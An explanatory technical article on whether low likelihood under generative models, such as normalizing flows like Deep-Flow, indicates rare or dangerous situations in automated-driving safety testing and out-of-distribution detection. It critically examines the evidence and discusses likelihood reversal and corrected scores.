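# Likelihood under a generative model as a measure of rarity and risk in safety-critical systems

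## What likelihood, rarity and risk mean

A generative model is a statistical model fitted to data so that it can produce more data of the same kind. Many generative models can also compute the probability density at a given input, which is the input's likelihood. Engineers who build systems that can hurt people, especially automated vehicles, treat a low likelihood as a warning that the system faces something unfamiliar. They also pick recordings with low likelihood as test cases, and cite likelihoods when they argue that a system is safe enough to release.

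A car that moves into the lane just ahead of another vehicle, called a cut-in, can come closer to that vehicle than drivers normally allow, even if it keeps its speed and nobody brakes hard. In *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Guillen-Perez (2026) trained a model called Deep-Flow on 250,000 scenes from a public collection of driving logs. The low-scoring trajectories included cut-ins of this kind that simple rules for hard braking and sharp swerving had missed.

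Guillen-Perez uses a low likelihood score as a "proxy for safety risk", which takes two inferences: that a manoeuvre with low likelihood is rare, and that a rare manoeuvre is dangerous. Neither follows from the definition of likelihood, and either can fail without the other. The second inference is easy to make without noticing. For example, Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, propose to bias their test sampling towards "safety-critical situations, i.e., the tails of the probability distribution", as if the two were the same.

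### Density and probability

Density is probability per unit of volume. Suppose the gaps at which cars cut in have a density of 0.02 per metre around 30 metres. Then about 2% of cut-ins fall in any one-metre range there. The chance of a gap of exactly 30 metres is zero, and the probability of a range comes from adding up the density across it. The same density is 20 per kilometre, although a probability can't exceed 1.

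With several measurements, density is probability per unit of volume in that many dimensions, and its values can be extremely large or small. Researchers therefore work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, and measure natural logarithms in nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7). In Guillen-Perez's validation data, the log-likelihoods of ordinary driving have two peaks, at roughly 165 nats for trivial manoeuvres and 55 for complex urban ones. Deep-Flow describes a trajectory by twelve numbers, so 165 nats correspond to a density of nearly a million per dimension, which is possible because the model concentrates its probability in a tiny volume. The 110 nats between the peaks are a factor of more than 10⁴⁷ in density, but plain cruising is not 10⁴⁷ times as frequent as driving through a busy junction, since both are common enough to form peaks.

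Inferring rarity from low density is still partly sound. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the usual rule, which sets a density threshold so that, say, 95% of the probability lies above it and classes everything below it as an outlier. If the model's density is correct, the outliers are collectively rare, because they would then have a total probability of 5%. But infinitely many other sets also have a probability of 5%, and the rule's only justification for choosing this one is the intuition that unlikely things have low density.

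### How a model computes its score

A normalizing flow starts from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian with density p₀, and learns an invertible function f that turns noise into data. To score an input x, the model runs f backwards to find the noise that would have produced it, reads off the Gaussian density there, and corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around that point:

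p(x) = p₀(f⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(x)/∂x|

The last factor, the size of the Jacobian determinant, is the local change in volume. If f doubles a single number, values end up twice as far apart and the density halves. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) fitted a flow to 2,916 cut-ins from highD, a set of traffic recordings from German motorways. They described each cut-in by four numbers: the forward speeds of the two vehicles, the sideways speed of the one changing lane, and the distance between them at the start. They measured the fit by the mean log-likelihood of cut-ins held out of the training data. They compared the flow with an older method, kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on every recorded cut-in and estimates the density at a point by averaging the heights of all the curves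 there.

Deep-Flow is a continuous flow. A learned velocity field v carries each point from noise z₀ at time 0 to data z₁ at time 1, and scoring means solving that differential equation backwards from the data. Where neighbouring paths spread apart, density falls, and the trace of the Jacobian of v measures how fast they spread:

log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ Tr(∂v/∂z) dt

An eight-second trajectory consists of 80 two-dimensional positions, or 160 coordinates. Guillen-Perez compresses these to twelve coefficients that retain more than 99% of the variance, which reduces the computation enough to calculate the trace exactly. After compression, two trajectories in the same scene get the same score if their twelve coefficients match, even if the full trajectories differ. The density is also conditional on the scene, including the road layout, the recent movements of other vehicles, the traffic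 lights and the lane where the vehicle ends up, so a low score means that a trajectory is unusual for that scene, but not necessarily for driving in general.

Autoregressive models break an input into a sequence and predict each element from the ones before it. The likelihood is the product of these conditional predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Image models of this type usually predict one pixel at a time, and driving models one time step at a time. Guillen-Perez objects that a product of 80 or more factors shrinks towards zero and that small errors accumulate over eight seconds. Adding the logarithms of the factors avoids the first problem. The second arises mainly when a model generates trajectories. When it scores a recorded trajectory, it conditions each step on the recorded past, not on its own earlier predictions.

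Variational autoencoders generate data from hidden variables z, and an exact likelihood would require an integral over every z that could have produced the input. They get round this with an encoder q(z|x), which proposes plausible hidden values, and they settle for a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation, taken over the encoder's proposals, measures how well the hidden values reconstruct the input. The Kullback–Leibler term penalizes the proposals for how far they lie from the distribution of z that the model assumes before any data arrive. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise in many small steps, usually have a similar bound, summed over the steps. An equivalent differential equation can give a likelihood directly, but this takes more computation. Bounds make inputs hard to compare, since a low value may mean either low density or a loose bound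 at that point.

### The typical set

A region of high density can contain almost no samples. In D dimensions, the log-density of a standard Gaussian at distance r from the centre is −(D/2) ln 2π − r²/2. With 1,000 dimensions, that gives about −919 nats at the centre and −1,419 at a radius of 31.6, the square root of 1,000. The difference of 500 nats means the density is roughly 10²¹⁷ times higher at the centre. Yet practically every sample lies near radius 31.6, and the standard deviation of the samples' distance from the centre is about 0.7. The chance that a sample falls within half that radius is below one in 10¹³⁸.

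Samples from a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian almost never land near the centre, where the density is highest, because that region has so little volume. A thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, which grows faster than the density falls until r reaches about 31.6. The region that holds nearly all the probability is called the typical set. Le Lan and Dinh formally define it as the inputs, or batches of inputs, whose average log-density lies within a small margin of the average for the whole distribution. For this Gaussian, the log-density of single samples has a mean of about −1,419 nats and a standard deviation of about 22, and the log-density at the centre is more than twenty standard deviations above that mean. The 95% threshold rule still accepts the centre and ranks it as the most normal point, because it keeps the entire ball out to a radius of about 32.8.

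The effect grows with the number of dimensions. In four dimensions, the number de Gelder and colleagues use to describe a cut-in, the log density of a standard Gaussian is only 2 nats higher at the centre than at the corresponding radius of 2, while the log density of individual samples already varies by about 1.4 nats. With thousands of dimensions, as in an image, the gap is much larger than this variation. An unfamiliar input can score above the training data, and some image models do assign higher likelihood to images unlike those they were trained on, a failure called likelihood reversal.

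Researchers usually measure how well a score separates two groups by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of positive cases that a detector catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold changes. The area is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector ranks the negative case higher more often than not.

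Deep-Flow reaches an AUROC of 0.766, which means that a randomly chosen critical event has a lower likelihood than a randomly chosen other event about 77% of the time. "Critical" means that a vehicle braked harder than 5 metres per second squared or turned faster than 1.5 radians per second, so the figure measures agreement with two motion thresholds, not with crashes. AUROC also does not account for how rare the positive cases are. If one recording in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that catches 80% of dangerous recordings and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises more than 600 false alarms for every true one.

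### Scenario, exposure, criticality and risk

The danger step needs its own terms, which in automated driving come from scenario-based testing. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) dates the shift to this approach to 2017, after other researchers had shown that proving safety by road mileage alone would be impractical. Developers now extract traffic situations from recordings, vary them, and test the vehicle's software on them in simulation or on a track.

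*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) defines a scenario as a quantitative description of the vehicle under test (the ego vehicle), its surroundings and the relevant events over a stretch of time. For example, a cut-in with a 12-metre gap and stated speeds is a scenario, while "cut-in" alone names a scenario category.

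Exposure is how often a system meets such situations. De Gelder and Op den Camp used data from twenty experienced drivers, who each drove a 50-kilometre route six times, and found 297 cut-ins in 63 hours, or 4.71 per hour. They then looked for a range of parameters such that a vehicle would meet a cut-in outside the range only 0.1 times per hour. A cut-in must therefore fall within the range with a probability of 1 − 0.1/4.71, or 0.9788. One such range covers gaps from 3.14 to 120 metres, ego speeds up to 50 metres per second, and speeds for the other car of 0.7 to 2 times the ego vehicle's speed.

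The calculation uses both the exposure to a type of scenario, as a rate or a share of driving time, and the probability of each concrete case once that type occurs. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) also treats the two separately. A model of cut-ins gives only the probability of a particular cut-in, given that one occurs. Unusual cut-ins as a group can still be more frequent than an entire type of scenario that vehicles rarely encounter.

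A car that cuts in at two metres falls outside the range that de Gelder and Op den Camp computed. So does a car that enters 150 metres ahead at more than twice the ego vehicle's speed and quickly pulls away. Both count as rare, but only the first is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues repeat a common complaint in the field, the "curse of rarity", that safety-critical events hardly appear in recordings of normal traffic. That may well be true, but inferring danger from rarity requires the converse, that rare events are safety-critical.

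The two cars differ in criticality, or how close a scenario comes to harm. A common measure is time to collision, the distance to an approaching object divided by the closing speed; an object 20 metres away, closing at 5 metres per second, is four seconds from collision. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, use post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another occupying it. They point out that a one-second interval can be extreme after one traffic history and ordinary after another, so they rank each interval among the futures that could naturally follow. Requesting the 0.9 risk percentile selects the interval that only about a tenth of those futures would fall below. This percentile is a real probability and, unlike a bare likelihood, it measures rarity on a scale chosen because it tracks danger.

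Risk brings frequency and harm together. In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, it combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm, where harm means injury to people, as Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise it. Engineers grade each hazard on three scales, which Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, lay out:

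- Exposure to a situation in which a failure would be hazardous runs from E0, "incredible", to E4, high probability.
- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time, runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

Koopman and Widen note that the last scale is a poor fit for a driverless vehicle, and Becker and colleagues simply assign C3 at the highest levels of automation.

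The three grades together determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. For a hazard with severity S3 and controllability C3, the level is D at exposure E4, C at E3, B at E2 and A at E1. If severity and controllability stay the same, a rarer situation therefore gets a less demanding level. A tester who looks for rare situations because they are dangerous is assuming that severity and controllability get worse faster than exposure falls.

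Risk can also be defined numerically, as in a definition by de Gelder and co-workers that multiplies the expected values of exposure, severity and controllability, described in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). In later work on flows, de Gelder and colleagues treat all collisions as equally bad, so risk becomes the probability of a collision in a given type of scenario. They calculate it as an average of simulated outcomes weighted by the density.

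### Four views of a low score

Guillen-Perez treats a manoeuvre with a low likelihood under a model of expert driving as rare, and therefore as likely to be dangerous. Other researchers hold that the raw likelihood is misleading but that a corrected score works, such as a likelihood ratio against a background model, which is a second density representing unfamiliar data. Le Lan and Dinh argue that density alone cannot define an anomaly, even with a perfect model, because an invertible change of coordinates changes the density without changing the situation. De Gelder and colleagues base their risk estimates on the view that likelihood measures exposure and that danger must be measured separately.

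## The view that low likelihood marks rare and dangerous situations

The proposal to check a neural network by measuring the density of its inputs dates from Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). At the time, engineers could show that a network did well on test data, but not that it would remain reliable in routine use, which kept networks out of many industrial applications. Bishop saw novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error. He devised a measure of novelty, studied how it relates to the reliability of the outputs, and demonstrated it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

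Bishop's measure, which leads to the density threshold described earlier, concerns the network's own mistakes. A network's output is unconstrained where there are no training data, so low density is a reason to expect errors. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, names the input distribution as one of several influences on reliability, along with uncertainty about the network's parameters and noise in the data it learns to predict. A network can therefore fail on ordinary inputs, for example where two classes overlap.

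The 1995 paper also treats probability and harm separately. In medical screening, mistaking a tumour for healthy tissue may kill the patient, while the opposite mistake leads to more tests. Bishop would weight the network's probabilities by the loss from each kind of mistake before making the decision, a step that a density threshold leaves out.

### The uniform background

Bishop justified the threshold by treating novelty detection as a choice between two sources. Suppose a fraction α of inputs comes from an unfamiliar source with density p_out, and the rest from the source of the training data, with density p_in. An input x is more likely to be unfamiliar when

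α · p_out(x) > (1 − α) · p_in(x)

Nobody knows p_out in advance. If it has the same value c for all possible inputs, the condition becomes p_in(x) < αc/(1 − α), which is a threshold on density. For example, if 1% of cut-ins are unfamiliar (α = 0.01) and these are equally likely at any gap from 0 to 100 metres, then c is 0.01 per metre and the threshold is about 0.0001 per metre. A gap at which ordinary cut-ins have a density of 0.02 per metre is well above the threshold and so counts as familiar.

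Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, strengthen this result. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that ranking inputs by the ratio p_out/p_in detects the largest possible share of unfamiliar inputs at every false-alarm rate. When the background density p_out is constant, this ranking is the reverse of the ranking by p_in. So if the background really is uniform and p_in is estimated correctly, no other score can have a higher AUROC than the likelihood.

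This is the best theoretical argument for the view, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the background distribution, p_out, is uniform. Järve and colleagues show that a density score is optimal only if all inputs with the same p_in also have the same p_out. If a cut-in at two metres and one at 150 metres by a car that is pulling away have equal density under normal driving, a density threshold must treat them alike. A tester worried about collisions would put far more of the background at short gaps, which would change the optimal ranking. *FLatS* (2023), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, warns that most distance-based detectors implicitly assume a uniform background and that this can cause errors. If unfamiliar data are far from uniform and overlap heavily with familiar data, a density threshold can perform arbitrarily badly. Whether a distribution is uniform also depends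 on the units, since gaps spread evenly in metres aren't spread evenly in seconds.

### Why engineers want such a score

The practical case for this view is stronger than the theoretical one. Fleets record few incidents, which makes it hard to train a detector that needs many labelled examples. A density model avoids this problem because it needs only ordinary driving data, which fleets record all day. *GDFlow* (2024), for instance, fits a normalizing flow to normal data from driver-assistance systems and uses the log-likelihood to find recordings that deviate from it.

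A density model also gives each recording a single continuous score, so reviewers can start with the least likely recordings and stop when they run out of time. A rule for hard braking only separates recordings into flagged and unflagged, and if it flags more than the reviewers can check, someone has to write a stricter rule.

Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* that in complicated traffic, hand-written threshold rules underestimate risk when nothing crosses a threshold and overstate it when the driver has the car under control. Listing every hazard in advance is also impractical. The researchers cut 100 hours of test drives on European roads into six-second windows and looked for unusual ones with an isolation forest, which measures how few random splits it takes to separate a window from the rest. This method doesn't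 compute a likelihood, but the motive is the same.

Le and colleagues had no labels to test the method against, so they wrote rules to generate them, and they call the resulting labels a proxy. One rule marked a window as anomalous if it had a high collision risk, based on a time to collision under two seconds with an object less than 2.2 metres to the side. Another marked a window as anomalous if the sensors reported severe rain on a dry road. The rules therefore give the same label to a near-collision and to what is probably a sensor fault. The method was built to find dangers that the rules miss, and agreement with the rules can't show that it does.

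### Waymo's search for rare objects

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), from the robotaxi company Waymo, was a better test. It used density to choose which objects people should label by hand. The detector finds objects in three-dimensional laser (lidar) data and draws boxes around them. A flatbed trailer and a family car both carry the label "vehicle", so counting labels doesn't reveal which vehicles are rare.

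They first trained the detector on a small labelled set. For each object it found, they took the detector's internal features from inside the predicted box, compressed them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and fitted a continuous flow to the result. They measured an object's rareness by its negative log-likelihood under the flow. They used features because flows trained directly on pixels had shown likelihood reversal in earlier work, and because features place similar kinds of object close together. Järve and colleagues later got encouraging results with a similar approach to images, fitting a density to the features of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The density separated these from photographs of other kinds of object in CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.869. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested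 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.731.

Jiang and colleagues at Waymo distinguished rare objects from hard ones. A rare object is one the detector has seldom seen, so training on more examples helps. A hard object is ambiguous in itself, such as a distant car behind a hedge that returns only a few laser points, and more examples won't make it clearer. Disagreement among several copies of a detector, a common measure of uncertainty, is high for both. The team filtered out most of the hard cases by keeping only objects that were less than 50 metres away and returned more than 200 laser points.

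To check whether the methods found rare objects, the researchers used each one to select 1,268 object tracks (a track follows one object over time) and counted how many were vehicles longer than seven metres.

| How the tracks were chosen | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.60% |
| Disagreement among detectors | 13.72% |
| Disagreement, hard cases removed | 24.61% |
| Low density under the flow | 30.60% |
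| Low density, hard cases removed | 31.86% |

The flow was not trained to select for size. The rarest objects also included truck loading ramps, protruding ducts, a motorcycle underneath a trailer, and a few bounding boxes that human labellers had misplaced.

Labelling these tracks improved the detector. When people labelled about 3% of the remaining tracks by hand and an automatic labeller filled in the rest, average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) on large vehicles rose from 0.436 to 0.571. The paper reports this as a 30.97% gain on rare objects. With 6% labelled by hand, the detector matched one trained on a fully labelled dataset.

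In the more revealing comparisons, which left out the automatic labeller, tracks chosen by the flow gave 0.483 on large vehicles, against 0.355 for random tracks. Choosing the tracks on which the detector made its worst or least confident predictions, with the true labels available, gave only 0.341, because these were mostly hard cases. Choosing the largest predicted boxes, a crude rule aimed at this one kind of rarity, gave 0.498, slightly better than the flow. Across all vehicles, however, the flow did better, at 0.882 to 0.865. This is a success for density as a measure of rarity, although the numbers come from a 2022 detector.

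The result also supports Bishop's original claim. The detector found fewer of the low-density objects, so the score predicted where the network would fail. But a parked flatbed trailer is dangerous only if the car fails to detect it.

### How Deep-Flow scores a manoeuvre

Deep-Flow uses the same mathematics to estimate a density over how people drive, so a low likelihood means that somebody drove unusually. Guillen-Perez expects the tails of this density to contain near-misses, erratic control and violations of the road layout. Bishop's argument doesn't cover the step from unusual to dangerous, since the fact that a network hasn't learned a manoeuvre is no evidence that the manoeuvre is unsafe.

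The data come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 250,000 scenarios for training and 8,856 for validation. The model places the vehicle at the origin of each scenario, facing forward. The model's inputs include the recent movements of the 32 nearest road users and the 256 nearest lines on the map, such as lane centres, road edges and crosswalks. Each traffic light's state is attached to the lane it controls. The model also receives a goal lane, which is the lane whose centre line is closest to where the vehicle ended up.

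Guillen-Perez represents the trajectory with twelve PCA coefficients and divides each by its standard deviation so that they all have the same scale. In training, the program draws a recorded manoeuvre and a random noise vector, picks a point on the straight line between them, and adjusts the network to output the velocity along that line. Training therefore doesn't require solving a differential equation.

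Scoring does require solving one, which Deep-Flow does in 20 steps. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of the trajectory x given its context C:

A(x, C) = −log p(x | C)

Because the trace is exact, the same trajectory always gets the same score. The calculation takes 41 milliseconds, and using more than 20 steps changes the score by less than 0.2%. These are serious advantages for anyone who has to audit millions of recordings and defend the results.

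Deep-Flow achieved an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.682 for a rule based on hard braking. No critical event scored above about 130 nats, while the easiest driving peaked near 165. Guillen-Perez calls this a "Safety Ceiling" and proposes using the 130-nat threshold as evidence in a formal safety case.

### What the labels can show

A recording counts as critical if it contains either hard braking or fast turning, so the comparison with the braking rule is odd because that rule is half of the definition. Applying both rules would give an AUROC of exactly 1.

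A yes-or-no detector has an AUROC of ½ + (t − f)/2, where t is the share of critical events it catches and f is the share of other events it wrongly flags. If the braking rule used the same threshold as the labels, it would raise no false alarms, and its AUROC of 0.682 would mean that it caught about 36% of the critical events. The other 64% would have been labeled critical for turning alone. Deep-Flow's lead over the rule would then reflect the mix of labels more than danger.

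The turning threshold, 1.5 radians (86 degrees) per second, is also peculiar. To reach it on a radius of five metres, about as tight as most cars can manage, a car would have to travel at 7.5 metres per second. Its sideways acceleration would be around 11 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can usually hold, so a car that really turns this fast is probably sliding. In recorded data, a fast turn can also be an error in the estimated heading, and some of the "critical" events may just be such errors.

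The labels also weaken the claim about the ceiling. Guillen-Perez writes that critical events are "mathematically prevented" from reaching high likelihoods, but nothing in the training objective refers to danger. The evidence is only that the validation set contains no high-likelihood critical events. If it had 100 critical events and none scored above 130, the true share above 130 could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The easy driving near 165 can hardly include critical events as defined, since a car that rolls along steadily is neither braking hard nor spinning. A driver who looks at a phone and hits a stationary car without braking might produce no critical event by these labels until the impact. Deep-Flow might give that trajectory a low likelihood in its context, but a test based on braking and turning is poorly suited to showing whether it does.

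Below the ceiling, the separation is weak. Critical events cluster near 50 nats and ordinary complex driving near 55. A gate at 130 therefore removes the trivial recordings but leaves the busy junctions, where a reviewer most needs help. The overall AUROC overstates this separation because every ordinary recording above 130 counts as correctly ranked. Among the remaining recordings, the AUROC is about 0.65 if a third of the ordinary recordings score above 130, and if half do, it is 0.53, barely better than chance.

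### What the density describes

Deep-Flow's density also differs from that of natural driving because Guillen-Perez weights the training examples unequally. Most driving is uneventful, and a model trained on it evenly will fit sharp manoeuvres badly. Each example's weight w is the path length divided by the straight-line distance, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with what the paper calls jerk energy. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, but the printed formula integrates squared acceleration, so hard braking raises the weight directly.

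Weights of this kind change what the model learns. If the fit is otherwise perfect, it converges on

q(x | C) = w(x) · p(x | C) / E[w | C]

where p is the natural density and E[w | C] is the average weight in that context. A swerve with a weight of 20 then looks 20 times as common, relative to a manoeuvre with a weight of 1 in the same context, as it really is. This adds 3 nats to its log-likelihood. The training objective also penalizes errors in position, which pulls the model a little further from the natural density. Whatever the resulting score measures, it isn't exposure.

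Bishop described a remedy for medical images in 1995. The network is trained on a set with a higher proportion of tumours than the population, and its output is then divided by the proportions in the training set and multiplied by those in the population. For Deep-Flow, the equivalent within a single context would be to subtract log w(x) from the score. Guillen-Perez uses the score without this correction.

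The main result depends heavily on the weighting, which improved the AUROC by 12%. If that is a relative improvement, the model without weights reached about 0.68, the same as the hard-braking rule. If it means 12 percentage points, the unweighted model reached about 0.65, which is worse than the rule. Either way, the model trained on driving as it actually occurs, whose likelihood comes closest to measuring rarity, did no better than a single threshold on braking. This is some evidence against the view that rarity itself reveals danger.

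A further problem is that likelihood measures deviations in the twelve coefficients in standard deviations, not in metres. According to the paper's appendix, the first two coefficients, which roughly describe speed and steady turning, account for over 99.1% of the variance, and those from the fifth onwards are close to numerical noise. If the coefficients were independent Gaussians, a deviation of four standard deviations in any of them would lower the log-likelihood by 8 nats, whether it meant a drastic change of speed or a wobble too small to see. An abrupt movement that the coefficients can't represent wouldn't lower it at all.

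### Scoring with the end already known

Guillen-Perez argues that when the model is given the goal lane, a low likelihood reflects how the driver carried out the manoeuvre rather than which way the driver chose to go. Without that information, the model spreads its density over every possible exit at a junction, so a well-executed left turn can get a low likelihood just because most cars go straight on.

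But sometimes the choice is the dangerous part. Because the trajectory determines its goal lane g, the two kinds of likelihood are related by

log p(x | scene) = log p(x | g, scene) + log P(g | scene)

Deep-Flow reports only the first term on the right. Suppose one driver in 10,000 ends up in the lane for oncoming traffic. The omitted term is then −9.2 nats, which is larger in magnitude than the gap between the scores of the critical events and those of ordinary complex driving. Because the reported score takes the car's final position as given, a smooth drive into the wrong lane may score quite well.

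Because Deep-Flow takes the goal lane from the vehicle's final position, it can compute the full score only after the eight seconds are over. It can audit recordings, but it can't warn a moving car unless something else predicts the goal.

### The case for rule-breaking

Guillen-Perez argues that likelihood is most useful where it disagrees with the braking and turning labels, which it matches poorly. The five lowest-scoring recordings in the validation set include cars that crossed lane lines and cut corners at complex junctions. Other low-scoring recordings that the simple rules had missed included illegal U-turns and a crossing of double yellow lines. A detector that looks only at braking would miss these even if it were well tuned.

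Helping reviewers choose which recordings to watch is probably the best reason to use such a tool. A reviewer who watched the lowest-scoring 0.1% of the validation set would see about nine recordings. These would plausibly be more interesting than nine chosen at random, but the evidence consists of examples. Guillen-Perez calls the method a "high-precision filter" but does not report what share of the low-scoring recordings turned out to matter.

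Some low scores may also come from the model's limitations. In roundabouts and sharp turns, the compressed representation sometimes produces paths that cross surfaces where cars can't drive. The model may therefore expect drivers to cut the corner there, and give a low likelihood to one who goes round it properly. Likelihood also reflects traffic rules only where drivers usually obey them. If most drivers exceed the speed limit on a road, one who keeps to it will get a lower likelihood.

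In the reply, Guillen-Perez also concedes that the most useful discoveries are behaviour that is "mechanically safe" but legally or socially out of the ordinary, which is hard to reconcile with using the same score as a proxy for safety risk. Guillen-Perez connects the two by arguing that drivers who leave the expected path are harder to predict and therefore riskier. That is plausible for a car that crosses a double yellow line towards oncoming traffic, but much less plausible for one that clips the corner of an empty junction at walking pace. Both can end up at the bottom of the same ranking.

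## The view that raw likelihood misleads but a corrected score works

A model can also assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data than to its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow gave higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View, than to the photographs it was trained on. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, reported the same reversal at about the same time, and credit Hendrycks and colleagues with a third report.

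Researchers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured an average of 3.46 bits per dimension for held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for house numbers, which were not in its training data. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ in density. A Glow model trained on house numbers averaged 2.06 bits per dimension for house numbers, only 0.33 fewer than the model trained on photographs.

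The reversal depends on the direction of the comparison. Glow trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs, as it should. But a model trained on clothing thumbnails (Fashion-MNIST) gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST) than to clothing, and a model trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder on two pairs of datasets and found the same reversal, so the problem isn't limited to flows.

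Newer models can still assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous flow on CIFAR-10 photographs by flow matching, the method behind Deep-Flow. Its likelihoods detect house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 0.105, while the same kind of model trained on house numbers detects the photographs with an AUROC of 0.980. Reversing the score would raise the first figure to 0.895 but lower the second to 0.020. Someone who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't know whether to reverse it.

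Many researchers accept that raw likelihood misleads but still want to use the model. They hold that likelihood mixes information about familiarity with something irrelevant, and that a correction can remove the irrelevant part. Several corrections scored very well in the papers that introduced them, but two studies from 2026 reran some of them on newer models and got much worse results.

### Typicality

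The first correction starts from the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that a familiar input should have about the log-likelihood that familiar inputs usually have. A value far above the usual one is then as suspicious as a value far below it. For a batch of M inputs, their test statistic is

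ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the model's entropy, or its average negative log-likelihood. They estimate H from the training data. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out familiar data, compute ε̂ for each, and take the 99th percentile. The test therefore needs no examples of unfamiliar data.

The test works well on batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. Averaging over more images reduces random variation, which makes a shift in the mean easier to detect. But a reviewer of driving data usually has to judge one recording at a time. If nine recordings in a batch of ten are ordinary, the unusual one moves the average only a tenth as far as it would alone, and the test can't identify it.

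The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar data have similar likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues found this when they trained Glow on faces and tested it on CIFAR-10. The likelihoods of the two sets peaked at nearly the same value, and the CIFAR-10 images as a whole were closer to the training average than held-out faces were. No threshold on ε̂ can therefore flag the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging the faces.

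In the 2026 rerun by Bomatter and colleagues, which judged single images, the typicality test raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.105 to 0.790 but lowered it on faces from 0.496 to 0.421. CIFAR-10 contains images with very high and very low likelihoods, and the images that the test ranked as strangest were mostly simple CIFAR-10 photographs. Kim and Yoon (2026) ran the same test on two other flows in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. The AUROC on house numbers was 0.887 with ResFlow and 0.493, about the same as guessing, with Glow.

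Driving data would cause another problem for this test. If half of Deep-Flow's recordings lay near its peak at 165 nats and half near its peak at 55, the average would be about 110, where there may be few recordings. The test would then rate a trajectory at 110 nats as more normal than plain cruising or an ordinary turn at a junction.

### A ratio to a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied the problem using bacterial DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will be given DNA from species that were undiscovered when it was trained, and it may confidently assign them to a known class. The researchers fitted an autoregressive model to 250-letter fragments from known classes and tested it on classes discovered later. The likelihood separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended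 heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a fragment, which is similar in many unrelated bacteria.

Their correction assumes that an input has a background part, x_B, and a meaningful part, x_S, and that the two arise independently, so p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S). They train a second model with the same architecture on corrupted copies of the training data, in which each letter or pixel has a fixed chance, usually 10% to 20%, of changing to a random other value. The corruption destroys meaningful patterns but leaves the overall statistics roughly intact. The score is

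LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels, and a low ratio marks an unfamiliar input.

On the bacteria, the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755, and the gains on images were much larger. It rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for distinguishing clothing from handwritten digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers. In the clothing and digits test, the raw likelihood had mostly followed the share of black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85, and digits have a lot of black around them.

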